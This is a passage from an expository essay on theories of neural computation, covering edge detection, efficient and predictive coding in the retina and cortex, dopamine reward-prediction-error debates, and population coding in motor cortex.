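The last step was to choose a direction for the derivative. Measuring it in many directions would require many filters. The Laplacian, written ∇², adds the second derivatives along two perpendicular axes and gives the same answer however one rotates the image. It finds the right zero-crossings if the intensity varies linearly along the edge, which is roughly true after blurring. Combining the Laplacian with the Gaussian blur G gives a single filter:

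∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the centre and σ is the amount of blur. The filter is negative inside a circle of radius 1.41σ and positive outside it, like an off-centre cell, and reversing its sign gives the profile of an on-centre cell. The theory gives a reason for the circular shape, since one round filter can replace many oriented ones. A difference of two Gaussians approximates the filter best when one is about 1.6 times as wide as the other. Experiments on human vision had suggested a ratio of 1.75 for the channels that respond to steady patterns.

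Marr and Hildreth also proposed how the cortex could use the filtered image. At the edge in the example, the on-centre cell at position 4 and the off-centre cell at position 3 are both active. A cortical cell that fires only when both are active would signal a zero-crossing between them, and one that requires a whole row of such pairs would signal an edge with a particular orientation. They suggested that some of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells work this way. A simple cell that just adds up light and dark, as on the usual view, responds more strongly to a bright edge than to a dim bar, so its firing cannot mean "bar". *Directional selectivity and its use in early visual processing* (Marr and Ullman, 1981) extended the scheme to moving edges.

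The mathematical weak point is that zero-crossings, as the teaching page *Zero Crossing Detector* notes, also occur at places that are hard to associate with edges. In a row of intensities 10, 20, 22, 24, 34, for instance, the second differences are −8, 0 and 8, so the zero-crossing is at the middle point, where the intensity is changing most slowly.

Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, was attracted by B. F. Logan's theorem that certain one-dimensional signals can be rebuilt from their zero-crossings alone, up to an overall scale. If the theorem applied to images, zero-crossings would be a very rich description of them. But it requires a signal spanning less than one octave, while centre-surround filters let through a wider range of frequencies, and nobody had fully extended it to two dimensions. Poggio thought it critical for the theory that experiments confirm or refute zero-crossings.

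### Fewer impulses for the same message

Two decades earlier, in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) had proposed a different purpose. He opened with a bird's wing, anticipating Marr's feathers, and argued that examining a wing more closely would be unrewarding for someone who did not know that birds fly. He wanted a similar statement of purpose for sensory relays and offered three that could all be true. Relays might detect "passwords", such as the frog's prey, let other parts of the nervous system control what gets through, or recode messages to make them less redundant.

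The third idea, which researchers now call efficient coding, uses information theory. A message with probability P carries −log P units of information, so a rare message carries more than a common one. If messages carry H units on average and last T seconds, and the channel could carry C units per second, then

redundancy = 1 − H/(C · T)

Redundancy is the share of the channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. Barlow assumed that a relay can reduce redundancy only by using fewer impulses, which it does by representing common messages with few impulses and rare ones with many.

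His example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. With numbers added for illustration, suppose that out of 1,000 short intervals, neither input fires in 900, both fire in 80, only A fires in 15 and only B fires in 5. The inputs use 180 impulses. An economical code keeps both outputs silent for the most common case and fires both for the rarest, when only B fires. X firing alone can signal that both inputs fired, and Y firing alone can signal that only A did. The outputs use only 105 impulses, and one can still work out every input from them.

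Y now fires whenever A and B differ. An experimenter who stimulated only one of the inputs would call Y a detector for that input. Barlow pointed out that the responses to either input alone cannot describe such a fibre adequately. Even a complete list of its responses would not explain why the fibre exists, because that depends on how often A and B occur together.

In an image, neighbouring points usually have similar intensities, so much of what a receptor signals is redundant. Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich turned this observation into a quantitative theory of the retina, which Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, reviews. Natural images contain most of their power at low spatial frequencies, in coarse patterns, and the power R falls roughly as 1/f². An efficient code with uncorrelated outputs has equal power at all frequencies.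 A filter that multiplies amplitudes by K multiplies power by K², so the retina needs

K(f)² · R(f) = constant, and therefore K(f) ∝ f

Engineers call this whitening. It suppresses coarse patterns in favour of fine ones, as a centre-surround cell does.

Whitening at every frequency would be a mistake, because photons arrive at random. This noise is about equally strong at all frequencies, while the image has little power at high ones, so boosting fine detail would mostly boost noise. Atick therefore assumed that the retina first smooths the image with a filter M, which includes the blur of the eye's optics, and then whitens it. Up to a constant factor, the combined filter is

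M / √(M² · (R + N²) + N₀²)

where N² is the power of the noise in the light and N₀² is the power of the noise in the synapses.

### Subtracting a guess

Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982) proposed that the surround predicts the centre's input and that the cell transmits the difference. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and later stages add noise. If the neuron uses its whole range for the small unpredictable part of the signal, fine detail survives the noise better. On this view, the retina protects the image for transmission rather than extracting particular features such as edges.

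Druckmann, Hu and Chklovskii describe the problem as a communication bottleneck, because many receptors have to send their information through far fewer output cells. In Srinivasan's proposal, feedforward inhibitory connections do the subtraction. Druckmann and colleagues propose a different circuit for the same compression, so researchers who agree on its purpose can still disagree on the steps.

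Srinivasan and colleagues observed that their scheme also satisfies Barlow's hypothesis. Prediction is one way to reduce redundancy, so the two accounts overlap, but they are not identical. In the example, the output is still partly redundant because the −5 at position 3 mirrors the 5 at position 4. Predicting each point only from the point to its left would give errors of 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, with a single number marking the edge.

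### Evidence that separates the accounts

The three accounts predict the same response in the example because it contains no noise and only one edge, but they predict different changes in the cell when conditions change.

Light level is the most useful of these conditions. In dim light the neighbours become unreliable guides to the centre, so a cell that predicts should rely on them less. Suppose intensities have a correlation of 0.95 between adjacent points and 0.90 between points two steps apart. If S is the variance of the signal and N the variance of the noise at each point, the best weight for each neighbour is

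w = 0.95 / (1 + 0.90 + N/S)

Without noise, w is 0.5, which gives the neighbours' mean in the table. It falls to 0.33 when the noise is as large as the signal, and to 0.08 when the noise is ten times as large. More noise also makes it worthwhile to average over more distant neighbours. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore predicted a weaker and more diffuse surround in dim light, and they found one in the first layer of interneurons behind the fly's photoreceptors.

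The retinal filter changes in a similar way in mammals. Atick reports that at very low light levels it stops suppressing coarse patterns and only smooths the image. His theory predicts this, because smoothing matters more than whitening once noise dominates. He also calculated human sensitivity to contrast at light levels a factor of ten apart, and the curves agreed reasonably well with measurements that Van Nes and Bouman published in 1967. Atick calls the prediction parameter-free, although he had to fix several constants. He used the same constants at every light level, however, so the change in the curves' shape came from the theory.

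Edge detection alone does not explain why the surround disappears in dim light. Increased retinal blurring in dim light would not explain it either, because the positive and negative parts of ∇²G cancel at every size, so a larger σ widens the filter without removing its surround.

A second difference concerns coarse patterns in bright light. At low frequencies, doubling the frequency quadruples the response of a second-derivative filter but only doubles that of a whitening filter. Atick found that the response of filters measured in bright light grows in proportion to frequency, which favours whitening over any single edge filter. This is weaker evidence against Marr and Hildreth's whole theory, in which each point has filters of several sizes, because a measurement of overall sensitivity would mix them. Atick's own theory predicts the behaviour of all the output cells together, and he did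 not expect it to match each cell closely.

Barlow's hypothesis also implies that the code should depend on the statistics of what an animal sees. Colour cells differ between primates and shallow-water fish, and Atick attributes such differences to the animals' visual environments. In the most common primate cells, one type of cone excites the centre and another inhibits the surround. In goldfish, some cells compare red and green at every point of their receptive fields, with opposite signs in the centre and the surround. This evidence is only suggestive, because primates and fish differ in many other ways.

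Prediction applies over time as well as space. Physiologists reported in 2019 that individual ganglion cells receive excitation tuned to several orientations, while inhibition lets only the start of each signal through. Such a cell responds to a new pattern, then stops responding to whatever stays the same.

None of this refutes the idea that the brain finds edges. The retina could filter signals for efficiency, and the cortex could then detect zero-crossings in them. The tests show only that edge detection does not explain all the properties of the retinal filter. To find out whether the brain uses zero-crossings, researchers have to study the cells that receive the retina's output.

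### Prediction errors in the cortex

*Predictive coding*, by Huang and Rao, presents prediction as a single principle for the retina, the relay between eye and cortex, and the cortex. In its account of the cortex, the predictions come from higher areas, which receive input from more of the image.

In a well-known computer model from 1999, each level tries to reconstruct the activity of the level below and receives back whatever it failed to predict. Let I be a patch of image, r the activity of the cells that hold the current estimate, U a set of learned patterns, and Ur the reconstruction of the patch. The higher level sends down its own prediction of r, called r_td. In the simplest version, leaving out a term that keeps activity low, the estimate changes according to

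dr/dt = (k/σ²) · Uᵀ(I − Ur) + (k/σ_td²) · (r_td − r)

The first term adjusts the estimate to fit the image, and the second pulls it towards the higher level's prediction. The variances σ² and σ_td² determine how heavily the model weights each source. Other cells carry the error r − r_td up to the next level.

Many cells in the visual cortex are end-stopped: they respond to a short bar, but less to one that extends beyond their receptive field. Physiologists had suggested that such cells detect corners or curves. The model learned from patches of five natural images, and when it was tested with bars, 28 of its 32 error cells were end-stopped. Short bars rarely occur alone in natural images, so the higher level predicted long bars well and short ones badly. When the modellers switched off the feedback, only five of the 28 cells remained end-stopped.

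An end-stopped cell could therefore be a corner detector or an error signal, and its responses to bars of different lengths fit both explanations. One way to test them is to remove feedback from higher areas. In anaesthetized monkeys, inactivating higher visual areas reduced surround suppression in lower areas, as the model predicts. In cats, removing feedback from the cortex weakened end-stopping in the thalamic relay. These results show that feedback contributes to the suppression, but not that it carries a prediction, because a general damping signal could have the same effect.

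The equation also does not require any cell to carry the error I − Ur. Its first term can be rewritten as UᵀI − (UᵀU)r, where the second part describes cells inhibiting their neighbours in the same area. A network built this way produces the same estimates without error cells, so evidence for the computation is not evidence that any particular neuron signals an error.

A more direct test would change what an animal expects while keeping the stimulus the same. An experimenter could play the sequence A, A, A, B until the animal expects B in fourth place, and then play A, A, A, A. A cell that only adapts to repeated sounds should respond weakly to the fourth A, whereas a cell that signals prediction errors should respond strongly.

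### The dispute over Marr's levels

Zero-crossings have not lasted as a theory of how machines or brains see. Some critics count this against Marr's whole framework. Pillow argued the critics' side in a debate at Cambridge and in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024). The neuroscientist Máté Lengyel defended the levels at the debate and in a companion article. Pillow had taught the levels for years, and he concedes that Marr's book helped make theory respectable in the study of vision.

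Pillow first objects that the framework favours theory. Marr called the computational level "critically important" and advised researchers to start there. Pillow accepts that this has worked for easy problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain locates sounds by delaying the signal from one ear until it matches the other, long before anyone found evidence of such circuits. For hard problems such as recognizing objects, Pillow argues, starting there led to dead ends, including zero-crossings. Programs that learn from large sets of images have since overtaken the methods Marr proposed. Recordings have also produced discoveries that no theory of the task had anticipated. Pillow's examples include grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, and replay, in which cells in the hippocampus repeat earlier sequences of activity.

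This is a good argument about the order in which to do research, but a weaker one against distinguishing the levels. Recordings revealed that grid cells exist but not why an animal should have them, which was Marr's complaint about the grandmother cell. The retina also supports both sides. Barlow arrived at redundancy reduction by puzzling over data from the cat, as Pillow would recommend, but redundancy reduction is a theory of what the retina computes and why. The edge theory failed to explain the effects of dim light because it assigned the retina the wrong purpose, or at least an incomplete one, and the theories that replaced it are also theories of purpose.

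Poggio wrote in 1981 that Marr stressed the computational level because others had neglected it, so Marr's emphasis on theory was not necessarily a claim that theory matters most. Still, Marr's published advice is more one-sided than Poggio's summary, and Pillow's reading of it is fair.

Pillow also denies that brains have separable levels. Programmers can discuss a sorting algorithm without mentioning the computer, but a neural network's abilities depend on its architecture and learning rule. He cites the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who observed that Marr's separation makes no sense to anyone who believes that the connections are the computation. The retina offers some support for this objection, because one cannot explain why its best filter is best without mentioning the noise in its synapses and the capacity of its nerve fibres. Still, Atick's theory uses only a few numbers about this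 hardware, and he derived the filter without knowing how the retina's cells are connected. This is close to the loose coupling Marr described, though the hardware influences the choice of computation more than it does in his cash register example.

Pillow's last objection is that the number of levels is arbitrary. Marr and Poggio began with four, Poggio later listed seven, and the philosopher Corey Maley has argued for two in analogue systems, where algorithm and implementation merge. Recurrent neural networks, whose units feed their activity back into the network, could plausibly belong to any of the three levels. Pillow prefers to sort models into descriptive ones, which capture patterns in data, and normative ones, which derive what a system should do to achieve some goal. This division suits centre-surround cells well, since the difference of two Gaussians is a descriptive model and the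 theories of edges, redundancy and prediction are normative. But it preserves Marr's main distinction, because a normative model requires a stated goal, and a descriptive model of the cell's responses can be equally consistent with several goals.

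## Dopamine neurons and reward prediction error

The evidence that particular cells signal prediction errors is indirect in the visual cortex but much more direct for dopamine neurons, a group of midbrain cells that release dopamine over large parts of the brain. Their firing closely follows one term of an algorithm for learning to predict rewards, and they are the best-known example of such a match.

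Researchers had connected dopamine with reward long before they knew about the algorithm. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, and drugs that block dopamine slow an animal's learning. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the dopamine pathways, often in preference to food. Many researchers thought dopamine signalled pleasure, but recordings from single cells did not fit that view.

### Bursts and pauses

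From the 1980s, the physiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in awake monkeys, "one neuron at a time", as he later put it (Schultz, 2015). *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combined the results with a theory. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on. The neurons now fired in response to the light and no longer responded to the juice.

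When a trained monkey made a mistake and received no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at exactly the time the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing happened at that moment that could have caused the drop. The signals reaching the neurons must therefore depend on when the monkey expects juice.

The dopamine neurons responded with the same bursts to juice and to a small piece of apple, but not to puffs of air on the hand or drops of salt water. Each type of response occurred in 55 to 80 percent of the neurons, so a recording from one cell was a fair guide to most of the others.

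### The temporal-difference error

The algorithm that explains this pattern is temporal-difference learning. It learns a value V for each moment, which is the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. At each step it compares two successive estimates:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The temporal-difference error, δ, is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

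Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the light comes on at unpredictable times, so V is 0 before it comes on.

| Moment | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, monkey waits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

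If a neuron adds δ to its resting rate, it will produce the bursts and the pause that Schultz recorded.

The same error also drives learning. After each step, V(now) changes by αδ, where α is the learning rate. Suppose α is ½ and there are only two moments between the light and the juice, early and late, both with an initial value of 0. On the first trial, the only error is 1, at the juice, and it raises the late value to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from the early moment to the late one produces an error of 0.5, which raises the early value to 0.25. On the third trial, the light itself produces an error of 0.25. Over many trials, the error moves back from the juice to the light, and the animal can learn from each trial without having to remember all of it.

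The neurons also responded when the experimenters delivered the juice half a second earlier or later than usual, as the theory predicts. But they paused at the usual time only if the juice was late. The model in the 1997 paper stores a separate prediction for each moment after the light. Taken literally, it would also produce a pause at the usual time after early juice, because the prediction for that time would remain. Adding the assumption that the arrival of juice cancels the remaining predictions fixes this. This assumption about how the monkey represents the task later became central to a dispute.

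### The algorithm came first

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference methods in the early 1980s, drawing on psychology, where learning from errors was already a familiar idea. If a rat has learned that a light comes before food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with a formula in which learning depends on the difference between the actual and the predicted outcome. Because the light already predicts the food, there is no error to make the rat learn about the sound.

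Theorists began to connect the algorithm with dopamine in the early 1990s. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) applied it to recordings that Schultz's group had published between 1990 and 1993. Montague recalled in an account by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the study was rejected seven times before it appeared.

The recordings alone probably would not have suggested the algorithm. Physiologists could have worked out part of it from Rescorla and Wagner's formula, which explains the burst at unexpected juice, the lack of a response to expected juice and the pause when juice is missing. But the formula compares outcomes with predictions only once per trial, so it does not explain the burst at the light, before any juice has arrived. Someone who knew only the recordings might reasonably have said that the cells respond to the first sign of a reward. Temporal-difference learning uses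 one equation to explain both the burst at the light and the pause when juice is missing, because the light changes how much reward the animal expects.

In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) defend the study of single neurons partly with this example. They write that dopamine neurons helped researchers realize that the brain uses temporal-difference learning. This is fair, but researchers already had the algorithm, and the neurons helped them recognize it. In Marr's terms, the computational and algorithmic explanations came from psychology and computer science.

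The recordings also did not show how the brain performs the subtraction. According to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard presented mouse data in 2026 suggesting that dopamine neurons and one class of cells in the striatum are central to it. The striatum receives dopamine and sends signals back. If the result holds, researchers will have identified part of the circuit almost thirty years after they identified the signal.

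### Switching the neurons on and off

A neuron's firing might track prediction error without contributing to learning. Optogenetics made it possible to test this. Experimenters give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then excite or silence them with light from an implanted fibre.

Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used blocking to test whether dopamine bursts can act as reward prediction errors. Their rats had already learned that one cue predicted sucrose, so adding a second cue should have taught them nothing. But when the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons as the expected sucrose arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, as they should after a real error. Chun Yun Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that briefly silencing the neurons acted like a negative error.

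The burst at a trained cue is harder to interpret because it could be either an error, as the equation implies, or the prediction of reward itself. Etienne Maes and colleagues (2020) tested these possibilities by silencing dopamine neurons at the start of a trained cue. If the burst is an error, it should drive learning about whatever came before the cue, and silencing it should prevent that learning. If the burst is the prediction, silencing it should make the reward surprising again, so rats should learn about a second cue that would otherwise be blocked. Silencing prevented rats from learning about an earlier cue but left blocking intact, which supports the error interpretation.

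These experiments show that dopamine neurons influence learning, but they do not show that the animal learns only the single number V. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) stimulated the neurons in three experiments while rats were learning which events go together. The rats associated the cues with the events that followed, including events that had no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves.

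In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the reward before the cue. Animals normally learn from this order too, but they did not when the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal, not specifically a value signal. A prediction error can fit the timing of dopamine bursts even if the brain uses it to learn something richer than V.

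### Cells that differ from one another

Schultz's monkeys did simple tasks and mostly sat still. Ben Engelhard and colleagues (2019) gave mice a harder task in virtual reality. A mouse ran along a corridor while towers appeared on either side, and then had to turn towards the side where more had appeared. The researchers imaged more than 300 dopamine neurons through a lens implanted in the brain.

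Many of the cells responded to reward at the end, but during the run their activity also varied with the mouse's position, its movements, the towers and other features of the task. Different groups of cells encoded different subsets of these variables, and neighbouring cells tended to belong to the same group. Some of this variation could still be prediction error, since a tower or a step forward can change how much reward a mouse should expect, but the movement signals are harder to explain this way. In any case, "reward prediction error" describes a response that most of these cells share but omits many of the differences between them.

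Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) found a different kind of variety, and again took the idea from machine learning. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses one value for each moment, which settles at the average reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, a set of units learns the whole range of possible rewards. One way to do this is to give each unit two learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones.

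Suppose that a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise. A unit's value V stops changing, on average, when the upward and downward steps balance:

½ · α⁺(1 − V) = ½ · α⁻V, and therefore V = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

An "optimistic" unit whose α⁺ is three times its α⁻ settles at 0.75, while a "pessimistic" unit with the opposite ratio settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.5 then produces an error of −0.25 in the first unit and +0.25 in the second. But if the reward is always 0.5, both units settle at 0.5, so the spread across units reflects how variable the reward is.

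Dabney and colleagues looked for this spread in recordings from mice that could not predict which of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, they would receive. The cells switched from pausing to firing at different amounts, and a drop near the middle of the range excited some while inhibiting others. Noise in the recordings or differences in sensitivity could also produce such variation. But the cells that switched at larger amounts also responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as the theory requires. Interpreting a burst therefore requires knowing the amount at which that cell switches. A single cell could signal that a reward was better than expected while the population average signalled that it was worse.

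### Looking back from the reward

The most serious challenge is to the algorithm itself, temporal-difference learning, which works forwards from a cue to what will follow. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals instead work backwards, checking after each reward which cues came before it.

The two can give very different answers. Suppose that a tone sounds 100 times, that juice follows ten of the tones, and that juice never comes without a tone. The chance of juice after a tone is 10 percent, but the chance that a tone preceded the juice is 100 percent. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

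P(juice after tone) = P(tone before juice) × (number of juices ÷ number of tones) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

The model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), stores the backward association, corrects it for how often the cue would precede a reward by chance, and uses Bayes' rule to predict rewards. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. In simulations, the model reproduced the classic results, including blocking and the effects of reward size and probability.

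Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. They measured dopamine release in mice with a fluorescent sensor in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. This method records the combined release from many fibres, not the firing of single neurons.

In the simplest test, mice that had never tasted sucrose in the laboratory received drops of it at random, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, whereas a prediction error should start high and decline slightly, because the first drops are the most surprising. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which is evidence against the idea that the response grew because they were learning to like sucrose. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one.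 A prediction error should be larger after a short wait, because an early drop exceeds the mouse's expectation by more than a late one does.

Another test used a tone that was always followed by sucrose three seconds later. The tones came at random times, so a second tone sometimes sounded before the first one's sucrose had arrived. In a conventional temporal-difference model, the second tone starts a new trial and the first trial counts as unrewarded, so the prediction error is negative. ANCCR predicts a reduced but positive response, which Jeong and colleagues observed.

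Jeong and colleagues also trained mice on two cues in sequence and silenced the dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their temporal-difference simulation could not learn this way, because the error has to pass backwards through the second cue, but every mouse learned. They also did not see the dopamine response move gradually backwards in time, although Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported this in the same year.

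All eleven results favoured ANCCR over temporal-difference learning "with conventional state space assumptions". A state is what the algorithm treats as the animal's current situation, such as "two seconds after the tone", and the algorithm learns a value for each one. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out every possible choice of states. They considered this a weakness of the theory, since the theory would be impossible to refute if states could be chosen without limit.

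### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In the main reply, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues from Uchida's laboratory used that freedom. They trained 30 mice to expect water after an odour, A. In every 100 trials, A came 40 times and water followed it 30 times. They then gave two groups of mice 30 more rewards in trials that had previously been blank. One group received this water without warning, and the other received it after a new odour.

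In both groups, water still followed A three-quarters of the time, and half of all rewards now came after A. A theory that uses only one or both of these proportions should predict the same result for both groups. But the mice licked less in response to A only when the additional water came without warning. The dopamine response to A also fell much more in that group than in the other.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this difference by the value it assigns to the time between trials. Suppose odour A has a value of 0.7 and the moment before it has a value of 0.1, so the error at the odour is 0.6. If unannounced water raises the earlier value to 0.4, the error falls to 0.3, even though A still predicts as much water as before. Announced water has a smaller effect because an odour and a delay always come before it, so it is further away during the time between trials.

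The explanation depends heavily on the choice of states, and Qian and colleagues tried four versions. A model with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, while one that timed the interval perfectly predicted a fall in both. A model with a single state for the whole interval predicted the right pattern, but it matched the size of the effects only with steeper discounting of later rewards than earlier studies had found. The best model had two states, "too early for the next trial" and "the next trial may start at any moment", and assigned a steadily higher probability to the second as time passed.

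Qian and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on the same odours and rewards, using only the temporal-difference error, to show that they had not just picked a convenient model. Networks of up to 50 units reproduced the main results and developed similar states on their own. A commentary in the same issue, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the findings reaffirmed the prediction-error account.

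In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a preprint from the laboratory that proposed ANCCR, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) replied that mice generalize between odours. If some odour precedes every reward, the general association between odours and water survives and protects A. With this addition, ANCCR can also explain Qian's results. The addition is plausible, and Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues point to signs of generalization in Qian's data, but ANCCR did not predict it. Both sides now need an added assumption about how mice represent the task to reconcile their theories with the results.

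The preprint's new experiment is a better test. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard only A, without sucrose, until they stopped licking in response. Another group heard A without sucrose, mixed with rewarded B trials. Later, both tones went unrewarded for a while, and then sucrose again followed each tone half the time. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40 percent of its mice never relearned A.

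ANCCR predicts this because the backward association changes only when a reward arrives, and each reward that comes without A weakens it. When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward on the B trials, the mice relearned A quickly, as though the rewards had not weakened the association.

A prediction-error model can explain the difference between the two groups by assuming that mice infer a new context when rewards stop and store a separate memory for it. To test this, the researchers gave a further group rewarded B trials only after the sessions of unrewarded A trials had ended. Under this assumption, the original memory should by then have been protected in its own context, but these mice also relearned A slowly. This is strong evidence against the models the researchers tested, though other laboratories have not yet repeated the experiment.

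The same laboratory has also questioned how the usual theory treats the learning rate. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave two groups of mice the same tone and sucrose, but with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The 60-second group needed 94 trials to learn and the 600-second group only 8.8, so both learned in about an hour and a half. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group. Temporal-difference learning can fit these results if α is ten times larger for the 600-second group, but the usual theory doesn't explain why it should be. ANCCR ties the learning rate to the time between rewards. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*,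 offer a third account, in which learning depends on how much information a cue provides about when the reward will come.

The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. Temporal-difference learning explains a wide range of results if the modeler can choose the states, and ANCCR explains some results that are hard to account for with temporal-difference learning. Both can explain why dopamine neurons fire in a burst at an unexpected reward and later at the cue. So even a neuron as easy to interpret as a dopamine neuron can fit more than one algorithm. The theories differ mainly in what the animal stores and how it divides up time, and the dopamine signal doesn't directly show either. To distinguish between the theories, researchers have to study the cells that send information to the dopamine neurons. ANCCR's proponents suspect that the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, holds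 the backward associations. In their 2026 preprint, silencing part of it just after each reward made mice slower to relearn an extinguished cue, but that could also mean that the area tracks how often rewards come.

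## Population codes in motor and prefrontal cortex

Dopamine neurons mostly resemble one another, but in much of the cortex neighbouring cells behave differently, and a single cell may respond a little to almost everything an experimenter tries. Physiologists who study these areas often look for a population code, in which the joint activity of many cells represents something that no single cell does. One could therefore reply to Marr that if describing one cell explains little, physiologists may have recorded too few cells, and describing many might explain more.

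### The population vector

The motor cortex sends many fibres straight to the spinal cord, and damage to it can leave an arm almost completely paralysed. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner published recordings from monkeys that reached from a central button to one of eight others, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction. They studied 282 cells that changed their activity when the monkey moved its arm. In 224 of them (79 percent), the firing rate followed a cosine:

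rate = b + k · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the rate midway between the highest and the lowest, and k is the most the rate rises above or falls below b. This cosine tuning is very broad. Georgopoulos and his colleagues found no cells that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions.

The firing rate of one such cell is not enough to determine the direction of a movement. If a cell prefers 0 degrees, with b at 20 spikes per second and k at 10, then a rate of 25 fits movements at 60 and 300 degrees equally well. In three dimensions, the same rate fits a cone of directions. Georgopoulos and his colleagues therefore combined the cells' responses. For each cell, they drew an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its rate from b. If the rate fell below b, the arrow pointed the opposite way.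 The sum of all the arrows is the population vector.

Take four cells of this kind that prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a movement at 60 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Rate | Change from 20 | Arrow's length along 0° | Arrow's length along 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25 | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| 90° | 28.7 | +8.7 | 0 | 8.7 |
| 180° | 15 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 270° | 11.3 | −8.7 | 0 | 8.7 |
| Sum | | | 10 | 17.3 |

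An arrow that extends 10 units along 0 degrees and 17.3 units along 90 degrees points at 60 degrees, since the tangent of 60 degrees is 1.73. None of the four cells has 60 degrees as its preferred direction. With the 224 real cells, the true direction generally fell inside the 95 percent confidence cone around the population vector.

To use this method, the experimenters had to know each cell's preferred direction beforehand, which they had found by watching the monkey move. The preferred directions also have to be spread fairly evenly. If a fifth cell also prefers 0 degrees, the sum along that axis rises to 15 and the vector points at 49 degrees instead of 60. A better readout could correct for this imbalance, but only if its designer knew about it.

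The population vector can also reveal a process that behaviour doesn't show. In *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989), a monkey had to move its arm 90 degrees counterclockwise from the direction of a light. Before the arm moved, the vector first pointed towards the light, then turned gradually to the direction of the movement at an average of 732 degrees per second, or about an eighth of a second for a quarter turn. A recording from a single cosine-tuned cell could not have shown this rotation so directly.

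### Direction or muscles?

The population vector shows that motor cortex cells carry information about direction, which makes them representations only in the most permissive sense. It doesn't show that the spinal cord uses that information. By 2000 physiologists had also found correlations between motor cortex activity and the hand's speed, position and acceleration, the force it exerts, the location of the target and the posture of the arm. Emanuel Todorov proposed that year that the cells activate muscles, a much simpler hypothesis that he argued could explain most of these results.

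The four cells above show why cosine tuning alone can't establish that cells represent the direction of a movement. Suppose that each cell pulls the hand along its preferred direction with a force equal to the change in its rate, and that the task is to pull with 20 units of force at 60 degrees. Many combinations of rates would work, such as 30, 37.3, 20 and 20. The combination with the smallest changes, measured by the sum of their squares, is 25, 28.7, 15 and 11.3, which are the rates in the table. Cells that produced the force with the smallest changes in rate would therefore have cosine tuning, although nothing in the calculation represents the direction of a movement. In separate work, Todorov gave a related reason for cosine tuning by showing that it minimizes the noise in the motor output.

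A harder problem for Todorov was that the population vector resembles the hand's velocity. By Newton's laws, cells that command force should follow acceleration instead. His answer was that activating a muscle is not the same as producing a force. A muscle pulls less strongly when it is shorter and when it is shortening quickly, so the brain has to send a larger command to compensate. Leaving out a correction for the geometry of the arm, his model says

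P = F + m·a + c·v + s·x

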